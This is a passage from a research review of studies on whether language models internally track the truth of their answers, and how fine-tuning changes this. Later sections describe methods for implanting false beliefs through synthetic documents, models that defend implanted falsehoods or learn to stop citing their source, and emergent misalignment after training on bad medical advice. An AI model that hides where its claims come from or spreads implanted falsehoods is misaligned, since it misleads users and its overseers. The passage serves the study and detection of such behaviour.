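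The probe was much worse at predicting which errors Gemma could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's outputs predicted this no better than chance. The surface classifier predicted the correctness of second answers with an AUROC of 0.585. The two AUROCs may not come from the same set of answers, but they are close enough that we need more evidence to claim the model represents its ability to correct an error.

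Another experiment is relevant to the training data for Yang and Jia's probes. On a subset of 1,929 questions, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma either its own answer or a wrong answer written by GPT-4o, labeling both "the candidate's answer". Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of GPT-4o's most plausible ones. A probe trained on another model's errors may therefore learn from errors that the tested model easily rejects, and then perform poorly on the model's own.

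### Information that has no effect

Kumaran and colleagues also tested which hidden states affected the verdict. They replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, so that Gemma's input no longer contained the answer it was supposed to check. They used d′ to measure how well the verdicts distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the newline's original hidden state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89.

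Restoring the hidden state at the next token had no effect on the model's ability to detect errors, and neither did restoring it nine tokens after the newline. Yet probes could predict the verdict from both positions.

A signal that a probe can read meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use only if the model also uses it.

A signal can also affect the output without being necessary. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's state with an average, Gemma detected errors as well as before. Replacing the last answer token's state in the same way severely reduced detection at early and middle layers. At layer 27, d′, a measure of detection sensitivity, was 0.82 when they replaced only that token's state and 0.31 when they replaced both. The two positions apparently hold overlapping information, so the model can do without the newline as long as the end of the answer is intact.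 Yang and Jia steered at the last answer token, and these results support the idea that the model's evaluation can be changed there.

A third experiment, in Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), gave Gemma multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. Gemma abstained less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence.

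The rival reading is harder to dismiss here because Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vector by ranking questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the option to abstain. The vector therefore already included a tendency to abstain, which makes it less surprising that adding or subtracting it changed how often the model abstained. Yang and Jia's vector doesn't have this problem, because it came from trivia answers and none of the labels were retractions.

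Given these experiments, an internal evaluation of the answer seems more plausible than a signal specific to retraction. In Gemma, the state just after an answer affects both a confidence rating and a verdict, which are quite different outputs. But none of the three studies used Yang and Jia's vector, so they don't show that the vector follows the same signal. A direct test would be to steer the model with the trivia vector and check whether this also changes its stated confidence and its replies to related questions, such as whether Clinton was born in New York City.

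### A near-perfect probe and a failed correction

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's internal information to correct its errors and mostly failed. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Yang and Jia had steered successfully, and asked it whether each case contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen missed 79 of the 144 cases that physicians had judged hazardous, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

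To steer Qwen, Basu and colleagues computed the difference between its mean hidden states for the hazards it had caught and for those it had missed. They scaled this vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it at layer 23 while Qwen wrote its reply.

| Steering | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Caught hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector, α = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, α = 1 | 7 | 7 |
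| Random direction, α = 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Learned vector, α = 10 | 19 | 4 |

At low strength, the learned vector was no better than a random one. At the highest strength, α = 10, it corrected 24% of the missed hazards and lost few of those already caught. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength. But at α = 5, the learned vector had a net gain of 10 cases while the random one had a net loss of 6, so the improvement at α = 10 probably wasn't just the result of a stronger disturbance.

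In a separate attempt, Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 internal features statistically associated with hazards. Setting the 20 most relevant ones to the levels typical of hazards the model caught changed no verdicts. They conclude that language models have nearly perfect knowledge of the task, but that current methods can't turn this knowledge into correct answers.

The probe's high AUROC is weaker evidence of nearly perfect knowledge than it appears. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so it may have relied largely on vocabulary. Authorship was another available cue, because a physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only whether a physician had written the text would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

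Qwen's performance was also better than it first appeared. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", but the model often gave the same advice in other words, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list of phrases, the share of hazards caught rose from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had probably caught about half of the 79 hazards originally counted as missed. Since the steering vector came from comparing caught hazards with missed ones, it may partly have captured how Qwen phrased its advice.

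The vector was also only partly aligned with the direction that separated hazardous cases from harmless ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.50. The model may therefore use the hazard information even though the vector failed at low strength. That failure shows that an excellent AUROC doesn't guarantee that researchers can find a vector that corrects the model's answers.

The size of the steering vector also partly explains why Yang and Jia found much larger effects. Basu and colleagues added a vector of length 1 at one layer, and at α = 1 that may be very small relative to a hidden state of 3,584 numbers. Yang and Jia kept the full distance between the average correct and average wrong answer, multiplied it by 2.5 for Qwen, and added it at nine consecutive layers. The tasks also differed. A model can produce a retraction just by rejecting the answer in front of it, and Yang and Jia counted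 retractions of correct answers as well as wrong ones. Steering that corrects a missed hazard has to make the model recognise a particular danger while still catching the ones it already catches.

The size of Yang and Jia's push also limits what their experiment shows about ordinary retractions. Additions at nine layers can add up to several times the usual difference between correct and wrong answers. Their results are good evidence that later computation responds to this direction, but it is less certain how far the direction explains the 26% of wrong answers that Llama retracts without steering. Copying the end-of-answer state from an answer the model naturally retracts into one it lets stand, as in the confidence swaps, would test this without pushing the model outside its normal range.

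## Instruction tuning, task tuning and training in stated confidence

Developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions, do a particular task or report its confidence. After any of these, the model may seem better at detecting its own errors, either because its internal signal of whether an answer is correct has improved or because its outputs reveal more of a signal that was already there. Researchers need to measure the hidden states before and after training to tell which happened, but some studies measured only outputs.

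### What instruction tuning leaves in place

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and responses. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the finished Instruct models and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning.

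Du and colleagues first looked at where the models store facts. Using the method of Marks and Tegmark, they copied hidden states one at a time from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. They then mapped how far the copied state at each token and layer shifted the model's output towards TRUE. Across seven datasets, the map for base Llama had a correlation of at least 0.979 with the map for each post-trained version. The correlation was just as high on facts taken from the fine-tuning data. Before comparing the maps, they set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences and probably makes the agreement look somewhat closer than it is.

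Two models can store a fact in the same place but represent it differently, so the researchers also copied hidden states from one model to the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, while copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained models apparently still use the old representations and have added new ones that the base model can't use.

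To find the truth direction, Du and colleagues gave each model four labelled statements followed by a new one. They saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and took the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false statements. The directions from the three Llama models were very similar. They then computed a direction from five datasets and used it to classify statements from a sixth. They applied the base model's direction unchanged to the post-trained models, as a frozen probe. The table gives the accuracy for Llama.

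| Test statements | Base probe, base model | Instruct probe, Instruct model | Base probe, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the Instruct model, the frozen probe did about as well as the model's own probe. Steering with the base direction, by adding or subtracting it, also changed the Instruct model's verdicts about as effectively as steering with the model's own direction. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the truth direction.

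Averaged over the six datasets, the frozen probe was 89.5% accurate on the base model and 93.2% on the Instruct model. This increase may not mean that the signal along that direction became more accurate, because two-thirds of it came from the statements about cities, and a uniform shift in those scores could raise accuracy without improving how they rank the statements.

The same method did find a change in how the models refuse harmful requests. The Instruct model refused 98% of such requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the hidden states lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction lowered it only to 95%. The method therefore doesn't find similar directions for every property, which suggests that the similarity of the truth directions is real. That similarity was tested on short statements written by researchers, at a token where the model is about to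 give a verdict. It doesn't show what happens to the score for an answer the model produced itself.

Post-training also changes how confident a model is in its next token, and Instruct models tend to be more overconfident than base models. One possible cause is entropy neurons, units in the last layer that raise or lower the model's certainty without changing which tokens it prefers. To find them, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary. They conclude that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence, because the base and post-trained models had mostly the same ones, with similar weights. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since they didn't compare how active the neurons were. A neuron with unchanged weights could still have a different effect if earlier layers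 activated it more.

### Errors that are easier to detect from outputs

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined both outputs and hidden states to test whether fine-tuning on a task makes a model's errors easier to detect. They trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B to answer factual questions, using LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require the model to recall facts, and from SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

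The models' accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, while the output measures improved much more. For Qwen on SQuAD, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of a score based on agreement among ten sampled answers from 0.61 to 0.75, averaged over the three methods. The probability of the answer also became a better guide to whether it was correct. Measures based on the entropy of individual tokens changed less consistently, and one became slightly worse on TriviaQA for two of the models.

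Hu and colleagues then trained a logistic regression probe on each model's hidden states before fine-tuning, and refitted the probe for each fine-tuned model. The probes read the second-to-last token of the answer, at the layer that did best on separate validation data. For LoRA, the table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the answer's probability.

| Model and questions | Probe, before | Probe, after | Answer probability, before | Answer probability, after |
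|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 0.753 | 0.722 | 0.698 | 0.762 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 0.809 | 0.864 | 0.815 | 0.866 |
| LLaMA, SQuAD | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.697 | 0.735 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.679 | 0.789 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.757 | 0.869 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.725 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.782 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.897 |
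| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.668 | 0.744 |

The answer's probability improved in all nine cases, while the probe improved in five and got worse in four. With DoRA and PiSSA, the pattern on the two recall datasets was the same, as probes got worse for every model on NQ-Open and improved on TriviaQA, though only negligibly for Mistral. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to the models' output behaviour and not to a stronger linear encoding of correctness.

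Mistral's results on TriviaQA fit this explanation best. Before fine-tuning, a probe on its hidden states could already rank its answers with an AUROC of 0.867, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the answer's probability to the same level. LLaMA's results on TriviaQA fit it less well because the probe and the output improved by similar amounts, so the internal signal may have become clearer too.

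The probe's AUROC can decline without the model losing information about its errors. After fine-tuning, the answer's probability ranked answers better than the probe did for all three models on NQ-Open. The model computes that probability from its hidden states, so they must contain the information in some form. But the probability combines information from every token of the answer, while the probe takes one weighted sum at a single token.

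Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement in output measures to more uniform answers. If a model sometimes replies with a name and sometimes with a full sentence, its samples differ for reasons unrelated to whether it knows the answer. They measured uniformity by the standard deviation of answer length. They also gave the original LLaMA model examples of short answers in the prompt, to separate the effects of format from those of changing the weights.

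On SQuAD, the examples reduced the standard deviation from 4.7 to 2.4 tokens. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, rose from 0.715 to 0.767. This is good evidence for their explanation, since AUROC improved without any change to the weights. On TriviaQA the standard deviation hardly changed, on NQ-Open it rose from 5.0 to 9.0, and the agreement measures didn't improve on either. Hu and colleagues take this as further support. But the prompt didn't make the answers uniform on these two datasets, so the experiment can't show whether uniform answers would have improved those measures.

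They also ran full fine-tuning once for each model and dataset. The output measures improved in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on LoRA's small updates. They didn't probe the fully fine-tuned models.

### Training on wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much larger improvement in probe scores. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained two LoRA variants on TruthfulQA questions, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe distinguished the hidden states of the two variants with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model. The same procedure reached only 0.72 to 0.84 on the original models, so the gain from fine-tuning was 0.16 to 0.28.

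This doesn't mean that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the original model, the two sets of hidden states differ only because the texts differ, but after fine-tuning they also come from two different models. Suppose the honest adapter adds a vector d₁ to every hidden state and the dishonest adapter adds d₂. If d₁ − d₂ is large enough, a probe along it could separate the two sets perfectly, even if neither adapter changed how the model represents truth.

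Zolfaghari tested for such a trace by training two more variants on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with honesty. A probe distinguished the two variants with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher from the first layer onwards. The direction that separated them was almost perpendicular to the honesty direction, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Zolfaghari reads this as a sign that the trace and the honesty signal are largely, but not completely, separate. Removing the trace's direction from the hidden states raised the honesty probe's log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, by 4% to 23%.

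The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because the direction that separates the two control variants could differ from the one that separates the honest and dishonest adapters even if both are only traces of training. A more informative control would train several honest and several dishonest variants, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest, since a trace specific to one pair of adapters would not transfer to the others.

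The probe transferred well to school and college questions from MMLU, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models, but a trace of the adapter would also be present there. When Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which adds to the doubt. It's odd that a probe should work on physics questions and fail on paraphrases of its training questions. Part of the explanation may be that the paraphrase test used adapters that were possibly configured differently, which Zolfaghari reports as a limitation.

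Steering along the direction was also inconclusive. The share of wrong answers changed little for most models and did not rise steadily with steering strength. At the strengths tested, the text often broke down into repeated words. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the models use the direction, and doesn't claim that the dishonest variants still know the correct answers.

### Similar hidden states with different features

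Comparing hidden states directly, without a probe for correctness, can also mislead. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. For the same text, the hidden states before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at each of the three layers examined, which would suggest that little had changed.

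Chopra then passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features had changed much more than the hidden states. For the model trained on logical inference, the similarity between features before and after training was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22, compared with 0.996 and 0.96 for the hidden states.

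The two results are compatible. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either vector. That is large enough to change a belief score considerably, since the score depends on a single direction. The autoencoder also exaggerates some changes. It sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift in the hidden state can switch a feature on or off. Chopra also used a dictionary learned from the original model, which may describe the fine-tuned model less well.

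Neither comparison shows whether the model's beliefs improved. If fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every hidden state, the input to the probe's final function becomes

w·(h + d) = w·h + w·d.

If fine-tuning shifts every answer's probe score by the same amount, however large, calibration may change but the ranking and AUROC stay the same. AUROC can change only if the shift differs between answers. In principle, even a tiny shift could improve AUROC if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Chopra's results give reason not to treat similar hidden states as proof that beliefs are unchanged, but they don't show which way beliefs changed.

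### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model directly to state its confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each question and measured the share that matched the most common one. They converted this share into a confidence value based on how often answers with that level of agreement had been correct, then trained the model to state that value with its answer.

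On new questions from the same datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence improved greatly. On grade-school mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The model's answers were about as accurate as before, so the higher AUROC didn't come from fewer errors.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If the rating and comparison tasks relied on the same improved signal, training on either should help with the other. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones on three datasets not used in training, again as AUROC.

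| Test questions | Before | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on comparisons didn't improve the ratings. Training on ratings mostly didn't improve comparisons either, although on the medical questions the model became better at choosing the question it would get right. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings, but for Llama it improved comparisons no more than training on comparisons alone did. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini ranked its answers better after training on ratings, but its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

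Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two distinct routines rather than two ways of expressing the same uncertainty. But they measured only what the models reported, so a model could instead have one internal signal and need separate training to express it in each format. Either way, the lack of transfer is evidence that training on ratings did not improve an assessment the model uses generally.

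*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports better transfer and measures hidden states as well as stated confidence. The two tasks for Llama-3.1-8B were stating its confidence and deciding whether to answer a question or hand it over. Training on this decision, with no numerical ratings, also improved the model's confidence reports. Transfer may have been easier because both tasks concern a single question, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task requires the model to compare two.

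The study compared the model's stated confidence with how uncertain it was among the answer options in a separate run. The two already agreed better than chance before task-specific training, and agreed more after instruction tuning and LoRA. The hidden states where the model reports its confidence also came to contain more linearly readable information about this uncertainty. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the stated confidence but largely preserved answer accuracy.

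This is evidence that training changes the model internally, mainly in where information is available. The study's interpretation is that training routes an existing uncertainty signal into reports and decisions. A model that is certain of a wrong answer and reports high confidence would score well on this measure, so closer agreement between reported confidence and the model's uncertainty doesn't mean that the model has become better at recognising its errors.

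Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used a training signal that does depend on errors. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Let C be 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the reply about its knowledge matched the result. The reward for each question was

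R = C + A.

A correct answer with "yes" earned 2 points, a wrong answer with "yes" earned 0, and either answer with "no" earned 1. Including C, the point for a correct answer, removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and then accurately report not knowing.

Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of ordinary gradient training because the reward depends on two separate conversations. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well. They repeated this from the new weights.

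They measured the result with d′, as Kumaran and colleagues did for error detection. Here d′ is the distance, on a standard normal curve, between how often the model says "yes" for questions it gets right and how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the published figures imply that before training the model said "yes" to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.29. After training, the rates were about 71% and 31%, and d′ was 1.02. Saying "yes" more often would have raised both rates but would not necessarily have increased d′. For the other four models, d′ rose to between 0.89 and 0.94.

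Park and colleagues also taught the models fictional facts before this training, which used only real trivia. The training still made the models better at recognising which fictional facts they knew, so the improvement wasn't limited to familiar trivia. However, the study's d′ and AUROC measure the model's output, because they are calculated from its "yes" and "no" replies or the probabilities of those tokens. The replies are about whether the model knows the answer to a question, not whether a particular answer is right. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so the trained model was judging a different set of successes and failures.

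### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what each method trains the model to do. Task tuning teaches a model to produce right answers in a consistent format but doesn't require it to recognise wrong ones. Training on agreement among samples can't teach a model to doubt an error that it repeats every time. Park and colleagues' reward depends on whether each answer was correct, so of the three methods it most strongly encourages a more accurate internal signal. Only a probe on the trained model's hidden states could show whether that signal improved.

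The probes also differ in whether they were refitted after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, which can make a frozen probe worse even if the signal is as strong as before. Hu and colleagues refitted their probes, which adjusts for the rotation, so rotation can't explain the declines on NQ-Open. The choice of token might explain some of them. The probe always read the second-to-last token, and the average NQ-Open answer shrank from about 12 tokens to about 5. In a short answer, that token may come before the name is complete. But fine-tuning also shortened the answers on TriviaQA, where the probes improved, so the choice of token can't be the full explanation.

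The opposite results on NQ-Open and TriviaQA came from the same models, training methods and type of probe, so the choice of questions alone can determine whether fine-tuning appears to strengthen the internal signal. The answers also differed before and after fine-tuning, because Hu and colleagues tested each model on its own answers. They excluded refusals, and LLaMA refused 5.9% of the NQ-Open questions before fine-tuning but almost none afterwards, so the later test included questions that the original model had declined to answer. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every model the same statements, but those statements were so simple that the base model's probe already scored above 90% on four of the six datasets, which left little room for improvement.

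Researchers could combine the strengths of the two designs by collecting wrong answers from both the original and the fine-tuned model, then running each model on the full set. Because both models would be given the same answers, a rise in the refitted probe's AUROC could not be due to a new format or a different mix of errors.

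## Fine-tuning a model on false facts

When training on correct answers raises their belief scores, the model may have become more accurate, or training may raise the score of whatever it teaches. Training on false facts can distinguish these explanations. Suppose a probe gives the true statement "Bakers usually bake cakes at 350°F" a score of 0.9, and the same statement with 450°F a score of 0.2. After training on documents that recommend 450°F, the score is 0.3 for 350°F and 0.8 for 450°F. Fine-tuning has made the scores less accurate, because the false statement now scores higher. The probe may still be measuring belief correctly, if the model now believes that 450°F is usual. If the scores had stayed the same while the model recommended 450°F, the training would have changed only what the model says.

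### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, trains a model on invented documents written as if a false claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied it mainly to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one fact at a time. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the description would have to cover whether a year on Earth was still the same length.

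A language model then proposed document types, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each. It wrote, criticised and revised the documents. For each fact, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens.

Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter to predict the text of these documents token by token, as in a model's original training. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag before each synthetic document. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when asked about something else. The tests used ordinary conversations, so the model had to use the claim in a different format from the documents it was trained on.

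The implanted belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the description, the model answered direct questions about as well but was worse at applying the fact elsewhere. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without connecting it to much else. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions instead of fictional ones made no clear difference.

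### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test whether the model applies the fact in related contexts, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent the fact the way they represent genuine knowledge. Their 24 false facts fell into four classes.

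| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | What really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that contradict the claim on inspection |
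| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and they kept the most convincing one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to a property, such as cakes to 350°F. They split each description into single-sentence claims and edited these into the model.

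To test whether the model applied a fact, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. A model trained on the cake claim might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and SDF did well on these tasks, though less well with egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, but it was built for short edits, so the result is weak evidence of how well it changes a single association.

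Slocum and colleagues challenged the false claims in three ways. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while SDF models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to convince the second model. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering also had little effect on the implanted beliefs.

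Egregious facts were again the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, this inconsistency would count against calling the law a belief of the model. Success in training a model on a false fact also depended on the probability the original model gave to the false option, which explained about 60% of the variation on most tests.

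### Standard and adversarial probes

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. For each false fact, they then scored one statement with the false answer and one with the true answer. They counted the fact as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

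Both SDF and prompting reversed the probe's classifications in this way for most facts outside the egregious class. The probe was trained on correct labels for unrelated questions, so the reversals reflect a change inside the model. This is more consistent with the probe measuring what the model believes than what is true.

The result would also be expected if the probe measured how likely a text is, since training on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F should make that temperature more likely and 350°F less so. A useful control would train another model on documents that mention 450°F just as often but describe it as a mistake.

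The prompting result is another reason for caution. The probe rated the claim as true even though prompting leaves the weights unchanged and the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. A shifted score can therefore reflect how the model treats a claim in one context, so it is not enough to show a deep change.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They trained the probe on implanted claims, labeled by whether they are actually true, as well as the ordinary statements used to train a standard probe, so that it would find any direction that distinguishes the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

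The experiment used 60 facts: 20 false and 20 true ones implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, and 20 that were not implanted. Each probe was trained on 59 of these facts and tested on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by recognising that a claim came from synthetic documents.

These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. For SDF, they missed all the falsehoods about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can distinguish these falsehoods from genuine knowledge. This is a little too strong, because their method finds a direction shared by many subjects, and a single fact could have its own marker. We should also expect the probes to fail on events after the cutoff, because the model had no knowledge that could mark a false report about 2025 as less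 true than a correct one.

The two kinds of probe can disagree about an implanted falsehood and both be right. For example, a model might represent an ordinary truth as (1, 0), an ordinary falsehood as (−1, 0) and an implanted falsehood as (1, 1). A standard probe with weights (1, 0) gives both the truth and the implanted falsehood a score of 1. An adversarial probe with weights (1, −2) gives the truth a score of 1 and both falsehoods a score of −1.

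The second coordinate may represent something other than disbelief, so an adversarial probe's success doesn't prove that the model internally represents the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary a text was. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have used traces of that wording.

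### Playing a role

A model can also state false things because it is playing someone who believed them. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares several ways of getting a model to play such a role, using 15 historical characters and the beliefs of their time. Darwin, for example, believed that light travels through an aether. The paper rescales probe scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

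One version of Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on 300 answers written in character. A second had more intensive character training, first to favor in-character replies over its own and then on descriptions of itself as the character. A third was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, with no character involved. Training on narrowly harmful data like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

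| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | False claims defended when challenged | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on answers in character changed what the model said but hardly changed its scores for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. Training on bad medical advice changed those scores much more, even though the claims had nothing to do with medicine. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the scores of false claims that it never taught.

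The rows aren't strictly comparable. The third row covers different claims from the first two, and its behavioural figures span 13 categories of claim, but its probe figure covers only the two most affected. The study also reports the 0.12 for character training as a difference from false claims that the character would have rejected, measured at an earlier layer.

Probe scores partly matched the model's behaviour. For characters produced by training on answers, the model defended about 7% of claims with scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims with scores one standard deviation above. The average correlation was 0.21, so the score only weakly predicts whether the model will defend a particular claim.

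The study refitted its probes for the trained models because the truth direction had rotated. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.58 after training on bad medical advice and averaged 0.40 after intensive character training. For the medical advice, a frozen probe, which keeps the original direction, showed a rise at least as large as the refitted probe did. For character training, both probes showed higher truth scores for false beliefs of the period, but only the refitted probe showed lower scores for modern truths. Behavioural evidence gives some support to that second result, since the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did.

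Persona prompts mostly left the false beliefs on the false side of the scale, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts moved false facts to the true side. Slocum and colleagues chose their prompts to argue for one particular claim, while a persona prompt describes a character and leaves the model to work out what that person believed. Many historical beliefs also contradict basic science, and prompting did badly on such facts in both studies.

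### Acting on a fact in the prompt

A model can go along with a false statement in its prompt while making clear where the statement came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe such statements instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts. Each document followed a tag containing the fact it was about. They then put a new false fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

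Their "belief rate" counts a response only if it follows the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cites the tag or the prompt. In one test on 80 new facts, the original model followed the fact in 30% of responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. On simple questions about another set of new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model was still easier to talk out of a claim than a model that had learned the claim through its own SDF run.

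Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source. Behavioural tests can't detect that, so they also examined the model's hidden states.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens rather than a truth probe. The lens converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words that state would favour at the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model processed an answer. These words came up often when the original model was given a false fact in the tag. When the trained model was given a false fact there, they came up about as rarely as they did for true facts.

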